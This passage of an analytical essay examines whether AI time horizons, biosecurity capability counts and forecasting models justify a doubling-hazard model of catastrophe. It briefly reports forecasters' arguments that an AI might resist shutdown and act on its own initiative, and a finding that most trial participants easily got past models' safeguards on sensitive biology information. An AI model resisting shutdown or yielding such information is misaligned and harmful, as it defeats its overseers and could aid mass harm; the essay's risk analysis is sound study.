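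As the target gets closer, a forecast depends less on the doubling time and more on the starting point. Going from 40 hours to the one-month target of 167 hours takes only about two doublings, and the 2.3-fold error that ErnestScribbler says the horizons may contain equals about 1.2 doublings. METR's two figures for GPT-5.6 Sol fall on opposite sides of the target, so by one of them AI agents have already passed it.

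The target in the table also requires only a 50% success rate. If the 80% horizon remains a fifth as long as the 50% horizon, reaching a one-month horizon at 80% success takes another 2.3 doublings. That adds about eight months at the latest rate, or 4.6 years if each doubling takes two years.

### Other kinds of work

METR's tasks suit AI agents unusually well because each has complete instructions and a program can score it. Its two-hour tasks represent what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours, not what someone who already knows the project could do. In METR's original paper, agents did worse on messier tasks. In later research, their performance was substantially lower when people judged the whole result than when it was scored automatically.

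METR also calculated horizons for other domains and found similar exponential trends but very different levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. If agents' horizon for some skill is a thousand times shorter than their horizon for software, they are ten doublings behind. Reaching the present software level would take three years at 3.6 months per doubling and almost six years at seven months.

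The agreement between domains supports the trend less strongly than it seems to. A critic of METR's chart, commenting at Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, objects that annotators guessed many of the task times in the other domains, and that AI companies train their models heavily for all of these tests. If so, the domains could share the same errors. The time a task takes humans can also be a poor guide to its difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found little correlation between human time and AI success in video understanding, and that other researchers found the same for a wide range of economic tasks. In such fields, a 50% horizon is close to meaningless because longer tasks are not reliably harder.

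*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a public collection of mathematical programming problems. The method ranked the models clearly, but the time horizons depended on which people the models were compared with, the type of problem and the mix of attempts. The paper therefore treats the horizons as summaries of performance on one test, not as fixed properties of a model. The same caution applies to cybersecurity, which METR includes in its suite but does not report separately in the headline trend, and even more to biology, which the suite hardly covers.

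Records of real work suggest much shorter time horizons than METR's chart does. In November OpenAI reported that its models perform worse on tasks assigned by its own employees than on METR's original tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared figures from inside OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from METR's data. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Faisal puts the internal horizons at an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google.

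A constant gap of that size would be about five doublings, or a year and a half at the latest rate, and would not affect the doubling time. More importantly, Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation did. If that continues, the horizon will double more slowly on real work than on METR's tasks. But four months is a short period, and Naam had to infer the models' METR horizons from their scores on other tests. Employees may also have assigned harder tasks as the models improved, which would make the growth look slower than it was.

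Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's daily work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two that scored highest on its general index of AI capability.

### Indices without a doubling time

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Its method, which resembles Nguyen and Fithian's, estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together from the pattern of scores. Because it doesn't need data on how long tasks take people, it can include far more tests than METR's measure, but its points have no meaning outside the index. The zero point is arbitrary, so a score of 150 doesn't represent one and a half times the ability of a score of 100, and the index has no doubling time. It can show only whether models are gaining points faster than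 they used to.

Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, which mostly cover programming and mathematics. AI companies have concentrated on both fields, where a computer can easily check the answers. Progress on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning test that gives models no external tools, showed no acceleration, although Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. The acceleration may therefore be limited to the kinds of work that suit reinforcement learning.

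The strongest evidence of recent acceleration comes from one company, Anthropic. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared internal data on its research, including test scores for unreleased models, and let METR interview its staff. Scores on Anthropic's own capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Drawing on other evidence as well, METR estimates the acceleration at about twofold, with a range from 1.3 to 3. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration, but has no decisive evidence.

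Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) accepts the conclusion in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, but concedes that the public models alone could show a single jump followed by growth at the old rate. The acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included.

If time horizons rose in step with the index, a 1.9-fold acceleration would shorten a doubling time of 89 days to about 47. METR's November estimate of about 110 days shows no such shortening. Both results can still be right, because the November chart covers public models and a trend line responds slowly to a recent change. For the same reasons, using a doubling time of six or seven weeks in a forecast would be premature.

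### Why a doubled horizon is not a doubled danger

METR's data do not justify assuming that the number of actors in the base case doubles every 3.6 months. A horizon describes how long a task an AI agent can complete, while the hazard depends on how many people try to cause a catastrophe and how likely each is to succeed. If the number of actors did double that fast, the median date of catastrophe would be about three years away.

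Even an attack that consisted entirely of software work would not become twice as likely to succeed each time the horizon doubled. Suppose the attack required one 40-hour task and the agent's success rate followed METR's curve with the β of 0.6 implied by the original data.

| Agent's 50% time horizon | Chance of completing a 40-hour task |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4% |
| 2 hours | 7% |
| 8 hours | 20% |
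| 32 hours | 45% |
| 64 hours | 60% |
| 128 hours | 73% |

In this table, the horizon grows 128-fold, but the chance of success grows only 18-fold. The first doubling raises the chance by about three-quarters, and the last raises it by about a fifth. Once the agent nearly always succeeds, further doublings add almost nothing to the danger from this attack, although they may make longer and more harmful attacks possible.

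An attacker can also try again. At a 7% success rate, ten independent attempts would have a 52% chance of at least one success. The true chance would be lower because repeated runs of an agent on the same task usually end the same way. How much lower depends on whether the attacker can recognise a failure and change the approach, which METR's success rates do not measure.

Real attacks may include steps that no agent can perform on a computer, such as obtaining materials or growing an organism. If one of those steps limits the attacker, doubling the length of the software tasks that AI can complete has little effect on the hazard. The same doubling could multiply the hazard many times over if software skill is the only thing missing, because it could make an attack possible for many people at once.

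Even for ordinary work, it is hard to infer an AI agent's practical effect from its time horizon. METR explains in its January note on the limits of its measure that estimating how much an agent speeds up research would require knowing how long people take on tasks of each length with an agent's help. That requires detailed records of people at work, such as screen recordings, and the success rates of agents working alone are not a substitute.

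## Whether cheaper technology has produced more people able to cause mass harm

Nobody has shown that the number of people able to cause mass harm grows as fast as prices fall. Estimates of how many people could misuse biology range from a few dozen to tens of thousands, and no one has made the same count at two different dates. In the largest laboratory trial so far, run in 2025, novices with AI help were no more likely to finish the work than those without it, though newer models may help more.

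### How many people could misuse biology

Kevin Esvelt, a biotechnologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has made the best-known estimates. In his testimony to the US Congress, *Pandemic virus prediction and the proliferation of accessible weapons of mass destruction* (2021), he started from the two million people worldwide who had earned doctorates in relevant fields over 30 years. He assumed that one in 20 had some relevant laboratory training and that one in 20 of those was skilled enough to assemble a virus from published instructions. That leaves about 5,000 people, and he thought technicians and students might add a similar number.

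A year later, in *Delay, Detect, Defend*, Esvelt (2022) put the number of doctorate-holders at perhaps 30,000. This time he started with the roughly 2,500 virology doctorates awarded in the United States over 20 years. He added three times as many scientists from other fields who work with viruses, then tripled the total because the United States trains about a third of such scientists. His two estimates differ because he changed his method, so the doubling time they imply, just over four months, does not measure real growth.

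His first calculation implies slow growth. Two million doctorates in 30 years averages 67,000 a year, and at that pace the total would take another 30 years to double, even if nobody retired. In the base case of 100 actors, a 30-year doubling time puts the median date of catastrophe more than 120 years away.

Neither calculation includes the price of DNA. Esvelt notes that synthetic genes had become a thousand times cheaper since 2002, but he counts people by their training because he thinks money is no longer the main obstacle. If he is right, further price cuts will add few people capable of causing mass harm.

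He expects better instructions to produce faster growth. He says other laboratories typically reproduce an advance within one year, undergraduates within five, and high-school students within 12 or 13. He also thinks the number of people with access to a pandemic weapon is currently zero, because nobody has publicly identified a virus likely to cause a new pandemic. If researchers publicly identified one, the number would jump to thousands at once, an increase that a doubling time can't describe because it starts from zero.

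Other specialists disagree about the number by more than a factor of 100. Olvera reports two estimates for the United States in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*. Matt Sharkey of the research organisation RAND estimated 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities, and up to three times as many including industry. Michael Montague, a biosecurity specialist, began with a larger pool of 400,000 to 700,000 but ended with only 40 to 70. He thought one step of the work was much harder than Sharkey did, and that only one person in 100 could use a laboratory unsupervised for long enough without anyone noticing.

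All four estimates are single snapshots, so they contain no information about growth.

### Trials of AI help for novices

The best evidence on AI comes from a randomised trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. Of these, 76 could use only the internet, and the other 77 could also use the leading AI models of the time with safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model the production of a virus. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

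Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates was 0.24 to 2.62. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. The results therefore make a very large effect unlikely, but they are compatible with AI doubling the chance of success or providing no benefit.

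The study had little statistical power because so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group did get further on average, with more people reaching 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. On the task of growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, against 55% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance.

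The two groups agreed that YouTube was the most useful resource, ahead of any AI model. Critics of AI risk could take this as evidence that laboratory work depends on skills that text can't teach. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis by the biosecurity group SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found that bad advice was another reason the AI didn't help novices. On one task, the original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as making the right choices on paper before starting the practical work. Their notebooks showed that only 29 had used an approach that could have worked, and that the AI had often misled the others.

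Twelve people completed that task, so the success rate at the practical stage was perhaps 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56). The 41% figure is an upper estimate, because the people who planned correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Even so, part of the null result reflects mistakes by 2025 models. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes.

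Studies done entirely on computers find much larger effects. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the hardest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a range from 2.63 to 6.87. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets that experts had attempted. The AI models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models.

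The gap between 4.16 and 1.4 is a reason not to use test scores to estimate how many people could cause mass harm, because solving a problem on a screen is only one of several requirements.

Trained scientists may also be a better group to watch than novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that AI could help scientists from neighbouring fields fill specific gaps in their knowledge, while specialists would mainly gain speed and help with troubleshooting. A trained scientist who lacks one piece of knowledge is much closer to being able to cause mass harm than a novice is. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* calls for pilot studies of AI help for experts, and for new trials about every six months. Repeated trials of the same design are needed to estimate how fast the number of capable people is growing.

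### Skill and motive

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, doubts that any of these technologies has produced many new actors. She writes that since the 1980s, commentators have said each innovation would let untrained people make biological weapons. She thinks they overrate written instructions and underrate tacit knowledge, the know-how people acquire by practice and cannot fully put into words. Teams and organisations hold some of it collectively, so no individual has all of it.

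Her main example is a Soviet anthrax weapon. A factory in Kazakhstan took five years to produce it, even though the institute that designed the weapon had sent detailed protocols and samples. The factory's staff succeeded only after the designers came to work alongside them. She argues that if a state programme with full documentation had this much trouble, a small group with an AI model would have more.

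Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, reply that "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills of very different difficulty. A beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days or weeks, but diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They argue that the simplest kinds of misuse need only the basic skills. The Active Site trial partly supports both sides. More than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be much harder, but almost nobody completed the core sequence.

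How well Ouagrham-Gormley's evidence applies depends mainly on what an attacker has to produce. It is strong for weapons like those in her cases, which had to survive processing and large-scale manufacture, but weaker for the kind of infection that worries Esvelt, which would spread by itself.

Lack of motive reduces the number further. Olvera interviewed practitioners with decades of laboratory experience, who think biological weapons are rare partly because they are bad weapons. An attacker cannot aim or time an epidemic, and for almost any practical goal a bomb or a gun is cheaper and more predictable. This argument doesn't apply to people who want mass death for its own sake. Esvelt points to Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that recruited a graduate-trained virologist to run its biological weapons programme in the 1990s.

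Multiplying the share of people who are capable by the share who are malicious wrongly treats the two as unrelated. Esvelt expects that a malicious person today would seek training in virology. Sotos made an exception for such people in his model.

### What counts of malware, attacks and incidents can show

Shovelain and Turchin compare biotechnology with computing, where the number of computer viruses rose steeply as computers spread. Defences such as antivirus software and automatic updates grew too, and no malicious program has caused a catastrophe of the kind their model predicts. This history supports their claim that cheap technology leads to more attacks, but counts against their assumption that each attacker's chance of causing a catastrophe stays fixed.

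Malware counts are also poor evidence about the number of attackers. One programmer can generate thousands of variants automatically, and security companies count each variant as a new program. Biological attacks may be harder to defend against than malware. A company can send a software fix to millions of machines within hours. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine in less than two days, as Esvelt notes, but manufacturing and distributing a vaccine takes months, and a virus can spread faster than that.

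Biological attacks are too rare to reveal a trend. Olvera counts one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001. Forty years without a catastrophe make a constant hazard above about 7.5% a year unlikely, since the chance of going that long without one at that rate is only 5%. But this record is too short to distinguish a hazard of 1% a year from one of 0.001%. It is even weaker evidence about a hazard that started low and is doubling, because most of that risk comes late.

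The record is some evidence against the draft's inputs. If Esvelt's 30,000 people each had the draft's yearly chance of 1 in 100,000, the hazard would be 30% a year, and there would be only a 5% chance of going ten years without an attack. Either far fewer people are capable, or the chance per person is far lower. Esvelt would choose the second explanation, because capable people have no suitable virus to assemble. On his view, past safety is therefore little guide to what would happen after someone published one.

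Counts of AI incidents have a different weakness, because they rise when people use AI more or report a larger share of incidents. Suppose ten times as many people use AI, each use becomes half as risky, and the share of incidents reported doubles. The count then rises tenfold even though the technology has become safer. Minor incidents may also grow at a different rate from catastrophic ones, so the doubling time of reported incidents is not a reliable estimate of how fast the hazard doubles.

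### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute used the Active Site trial to test how experts connect laboratory skill with danger. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the trial's results came out. The median forecast was that 12% of people without AI and 27% of people with it would complete the core tasks. Virologists were the least accurate, predicting 30% without AI and 40% with it.

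The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they learned the trial's results. They then considered a future trial in which 25% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of those without it. That result would raise their median to only 0.7%, and a success rate of 50% would raise it to 1.3%.

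By those answers, the risk doubles once for every 1.6 to 1.9 doublings in novices' success. If success doubled every two years, the hazard would double every three to four years, and the median date in the base case would move from 16 years away to between 23 and 27 years away. Success could not keep doubling for long, because a rate that starts at 5% reaches 100% after little more than four doublings. The forecasters expected much slower progress, from 7% in a 2026 trial to 11% in 2030, a doubling time of about six years. Parry and colleagues caution that AI has been exceeding most forecasters' expectations on written tests.

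In an earlier survey by the same institute, in 2025, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models matched a team of leading virologists on a troubleshooting test. The median expert estimated that mandatory screening of DNA orders, together with stronger protections on AI models, would lower that higher risk to 0.4%.

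The institute's largest exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Hadshar's account, written with the institute, gives the median forecasts for a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The last three columns show the average yearly hazard implied by each group's forecasts.

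| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Hazard to 2030 | Hazard 2030–2050 | Hazard 2050–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | 0.001% | 0.036% | 0.028% |
| AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% | 0.04% | 0.24% | 0.15% |

The conversion is rough, because the median forecaster may be a different person at each date. Still, both groups expected the hazard to rise until the middle of the century and then decline somewhat. Neither group forecast a hazard that keeps doubling until catastrophe is nearly certain. The median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among experts. Superforecasters put the risk from engineered pathogens lower, at 0.8% for a catastrophe by 2100 and 0.01% for extinction.

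*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) derives yearly figures for the risk of engineered pandemics, and these also rise in a single step. In its "time of perils", the yearly chance of a pandemic that kills more than 10% of humanity is 0.013% according to superforecasters, twice their baseline of 0.0064%, and 0.09% according to experts, about four times their baseline of 0.022%. These increases amount to one or two doublings in total, rather than one every two years.

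### Whether such probabilities can guide policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on numbers like these. Forecasters can estimate a probability from past cases, but extinction by AI has no comparable ones. They can also deduce a probability from a tested theory, as astronomers do for asteroid impacts, but nobody has such a theory for AI. That leaves personal judgement, and in the XPT a high estimate among AI experts was at least 100 times a low estimate among superforecasters.

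A good track record doesn't show that a forecaster estimates rare dangers accurately, because someone who greatly exaggerates them can look as skilled as someone who doesn't. In one thought experiment, one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and another gives the same probabilities but never goes below 1%. With a standard scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to tell with confidence which is better.

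The criticism applies fully to the 2018 draft, because its formula depends on a guess at the chance that each actor will cause a catastrophe, even though the formula looks like a deduction.

Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. A reader replied below the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. This is a good objection to their policy conclusion, but not to their criticism of the numbers. They place the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom, which is a political principle and not evidence that the risk is small. Both sides can accept Narayanan and Kapoor's more modest advice to prefer policies that help across a wide range of possible risks.

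### Safeguards as a brake on the hazard

One such policy is screening, in which companies that make synthetic DNA check their customers and compare each order with known dangerous sequences. Esvelt claims that secure and universal screening could reduce unauthorised access more than 100-fold. In the base case, if the number of actors doubles every two years, a lasting hundredfold cut in the hazard moves the median date from 16 years away to 29. If the number doubles every six months, the same cut delays the date by only about three years. A one-time improvement offsets a fixed number of doublings, so the hazard is delayed but keeps growing.

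The share of the market that screening covers matters as much as the accuracy of the checks. In 2021 Esvelt estimated that companies in the voluntary screening consortium held about 80% of the market. Even perfect checks by those companies would reduce access only fivefold for customers who chose a supplier at random, and by less for anyone who sought out suppliers outside the consortium.

Access controls on AI models have had mixed results. About 90% of participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues reported little difficulty getting sensitive biological information despite the models' safeguards. For this reason, the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 50 specialists, recommends several layers of defence, from limits on AI models to screening, monitoring and emergency preparation. Three independent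 layers that each stopped 80% of attempts would together let through fewer than 1%, but real layers are rarely independent, because a person skilled enough to get past one is more likely to get past the next.

Defensive technology instead makes each attack less harmful. Esvelt proposes better protective equipment for essential workers, germicidal lights, and routine sequencing of samples to detect any new infection that is spreading. Routine sequencing depends on cheap DNA sequencing, whose falling price the 2018 draft cites as a sign of growing danger. Since reading DNA has become cheaper much faster than writing it, falling prices may have helped defenders more than attackers. But lower prices help defenders only where someone pays for the monitoring, and BioWatch, the US system for detecting airborne attacks, has lost credibility because of false alarms.

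### Risk without more human actors

All these arguments concern people who misuse a technology. An AI system that caused harm on its own initiative would add to the hazard, however few people were able or willing to cause mass harm. This added hazard would depend on the number of sufficiently capable AI systems, and a single developer can run many copies of one.

XPT forecasters disagreed about how likely this is. Some argued that an AI system might resist being shut down and would need to succeed only once. Others thought that AI systems would have no ill intent, that the practical obstacles were enormous and that people would defend themselves. Their estimates depended heavily on progress in AI. Among superforecasters who took a follow-up survey, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed that AI could replace human labour in general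 by 2070.

In biology, AI systems still depend on people for physical work. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments and run the equipment. A user needs much less skill than before, but people built the laboratory, prepared its chemicals, restocked it and dealt with some of its breakdowns. Its demonstrations involved only DNA and related molecules, not living cells.

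## AI forecasting models and how their predictions have fared

Most AI forecasting models that use doubling times predict when AI will take over coding or AI research, not when a catastrophe will happen. Modelers have revised these dates by years, both earlier and later.

### Comparisons with the human brain

The oldest approach is to estimate how much computation a human brain performs and predict human-level AI for the date when machines can match it. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec expected this by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Kurzweil has predicted 2029 since 1999. Since 2001, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, has given a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) judges this approach's record to be surprisingly good. That is generous, since Moravec's first date passed without human-level AI and the other dates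 are still in the future.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report estimated how much computation it would take to train, not just run, a system like the brain. She assumed that the price of computation and the amount needed for a given result would each halve about every two to three years. Her median date for transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as large an effect as the Industrial Revolution, was 2050.

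The chip assumption has held up fairly well, because researchers have measured doubling times of 1.7 to 2.5 years for performance per dollar. The assumed rate of progress in algorithms looks much too slow, since most estimates for language models put the halving time well below a year. The table shows how much each error matters if a training run has to become a million times cheaper. It leaves out spending growth, which would bring the date closer in every row.

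| Chip price halves in | Compute needed halves in | Total cost halves in | A millionfold fall takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | 2.5 years | 15 months | 25 years |
| 1.7 years | 2.5 years | 12 months | 20 years |
| 2.5 years | 8 months | 6.3 months | 10.5 years |
| 1.7 years | 8 months | 5.7 months | 9.5 years |

Correcting only the chip price trend shortens the forecast by about five years, while correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress shortens it by about 14. The second figure depends on the algorithmic doubling time, which is disputed. With the 18-month doubling time that Patel and Han measured in small models, and the faster chip trend, the fall would take 16 years.

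Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model kept the brain-based target and added a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI. With Davidson's original settings, its median forecast was 2040. According to the AI Futures Project, compute and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected, and updated inputs bring the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. The model's structure stayed the same, so the updated inputs account for the whole shift of about a decade.

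### The AI 2027 model

By 2025, forecasters could extrapolate measurements of AI agents instead of relying on comparisons with the brain. The best-known result is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, a "superhuman coder" arrives in March 2027 and superintelligence follows within the year. Lifland and Jurkovic's *Timelines Forecast* provided the supporting model.

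The forecasters' simpler method extends the 80% time horizon from 15 minutes, with the first doubling taking 4.5 months. They gave a 45% probability to superexponential growth, in which doubling times shorten, 10% to doubling times that lengthen, and most of the rest to a constant doubling time.

All versions also assume that AI speeds up research. Lifland's central estimates were that AI already made research about 1.1 times as fast and that a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast. As this multiplier rises, the same amount of progress takes less calendar time, so even the version with a constant doubling time becomes superexponential once the speed-up is included.

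With Lifland's central parameters, the forecast date for a superhuman coder is January 2027 on the superexponential curve and September 2028 on the other, a difference of 20 months. The median across all the simulations was August 2027.

A second method, which Lifland and Jurkovic preferred, gave December 2028. It begins with a forecast of when AI will match the best human on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. It then extends the time horizon to a lower target and adds estimates for several other obstacles, such as working with large and complicated software. The critic titotal counts about 24 months for those obstacles before any speed-up, and 18 for the time-horizon step. More than half of the combined time comes from direct guesses instead of a measured doubling time.

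The scenario's timeline was faster than its writers' median forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, gave 2028 as his median forecast for the superhuman coder, and Lifland gave 2030. They chose 2027 because they considered it the most likely single year.

### titotal's critique and the reply

titotal, the physicist who wrote *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, objects that the assumed shape of the curve determines the dates more than the data do. To show this, titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points, each with three adjustable numbers. The fits are almost equally good, but one curve reaches an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other reaches only a few months.

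The essay then extends six curves to the two targets for a superhuman coder. titotal endorses none of them.

| Assumption about growth | Reaches 1.5 months of work | Reaches 10 years of work |
|---|---|---|
| Recent fast rate, each doubling 20% shorter | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential curve with research speed-ups | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Recent fast rate, constant | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
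| Gradual acceleration fitted to all the data | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run rate, constant | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth stops at a horizon of 10 hours | never | never |

The top two rows are now out of date. In November 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of recent models at about a working week, so their 80% horizon would be about eight hours if the usual ratio holds. The target of 1.5 months is about 250 hours. METR's long-run rate was too slow, because it would have produced an 80% horizon of only about two hours by that November.

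titotal also ran the research speed-up backwards. The model implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, although Jurkovic had estimated that AI assistance made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster.

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* traces that discrepancy to a programming error. The code made research 3.06 times as fast at the halfway point to a superhuman coder, when Lifland had intended 1.87 times. Fixing this delayed the median forecast for a superhuman coder by nine months. After further corrections, many of them prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, the median moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

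The group nevertheless stood by superexponential growth and said it should have given the idea a probability above 45%. Its main argument comes from METR's original paper. An AI that can do everything human experts can do would succeed at tasks of any length, so its time horizon would be infinite. A curve with a constant doubling time never reaches infinity, so if anyone builds such an AI, the doubling time must shorten before then.

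That argument is sound, but it doesn't show when the acceleration starts. Lifland suspects that it becomes substantial at horizons of weeks to months. When he compared the difficulty of progressively longer tasks, his intuitions implied that each doubling was about 7% easier than the last between hours and weeks, and 30% easier between weeks and years. He calls these intuitions weak evidence, though there is little other evidence available. He settled on 8% for the next model.

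Cotra gives a more concrete reason why doubling the length of tasks that AI agents can complete might become easier as the tasks get longer. A one-hour debugging job is hard to divide among several people, but a month-long software project splits into parts fairly well, and projects that take years almost always do. If projects could be divided perfectly, agents that reliably completed 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size. She doubts that division will work that well, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

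The group also answered titotal's point that the curve reaches infinity on the same date wherever it starts, arguing that an AI with a shorter horizon should also have a longer current doubling time. A curve starting at 7.5 minutes instead of 15 would then take five months to reach 15 minutes and continue as before from there. This removes the absurd result, but the forecaster must know how the doubling time depends on the horizon, which is the point in dispute.

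### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the group replaced its model. The new milestone is an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The forecaster now uses the doubling time to estimate how much effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) each doubling of the horizon requires, instead of extrapolating directly from it over calendar time. The model then projects how quickly effective compute will grow, given the supply of chips, research staff and help from AI. The doubling time therefore gets longer if chips are scarce and shorter if AI assistants are useful.

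With Lifland's central parameters, the new model predicts a superhuman coder in December 2031, almost five years later than the old superexponential version. The AI Futures Project breaks down the difference roughly as follows.

| Change from the old model | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less speed-up from AI before it can do all the coding | 2 years |
| Slower growth in compute and research staff | 1 year |
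| Limits on the compute available for experiments | 1 year |
| New parameter estimates, mainly for time horizons | 1 year |

Most of the delay came from revised assumptions about how AI research works, not from disappointing test results. In particular, the old model left out diminishing returns, so permanently doubling research effort permanently doubled the predicted rate of progress.

Using his own parameters, Kokotajlo replaced superexponential growth with a constant doubling time, which delayed the predicted arrival of the automated coder by five years, to 2034. When he also shortened the doubling time to about four months, the predicted arrival was 2030. A difference of a month or two in the assumed current doubling time can therefore cancel most of the effect of assuming that the doubling time stays constant.

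After AI can do all the coding, the pace depends on what the group calls research taste, the ability to choose worthwhile experiments and learn from them. In the central case, if only taste were improving, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed would take 20% longer than the last. In 38% of simulations, each doubling would instead take less time than the last. The AI 2027 model had assumed that each took about 30% less time than the one before.

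According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a METR researcher published a simplified version of this model in February 2026. It forecasts when AI will do nearly all AI research and development. The simplified version is easier to check, but it is not independent evidence for the original's dates because it uses much of the same reasoning.

### The 2026 revisions

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) brought the dates forward again. METR's revised tests and new models had shown faster growth, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years of work to one. His median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

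In a plain exponential calculation, Kokotajlo's shorter doubling time brings the date forward more than his lower target does. Going from a one-hour horizon to three working years takes 12.6 doublings, which is 69 months at 5.5 months per doubling and 50 months at four. Lowering the target to one working year saves only another six months. When a reader asked why Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates still differed, the AI Futures Project put the half-month gap between their doubling times first among the explicit parameters. Lifland gave more weight to a return towards the slower long-run trend.

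By August the group wanted to rely less on time horizons, because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) introduced a measure based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extrapolated the uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's central estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Growing from 1 to 19 on the adjusted scale takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028.

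Coding uplift is harder to measure than a time horizon. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value, based on a METR experiment, while Anthropic employees reported a speed-up of 4 in an internal survey. The next table shows the waiting time for each starting value, with the requirement held at 20.

| Current coding uplift | Doubling time of 3.5 months | 5 months | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
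| 1.04 | 31 months | 44 months | 213 months |
| 2 | 15 months | 21 months | 102 months |
| 4 | 9 months | 13 months | 64 months |

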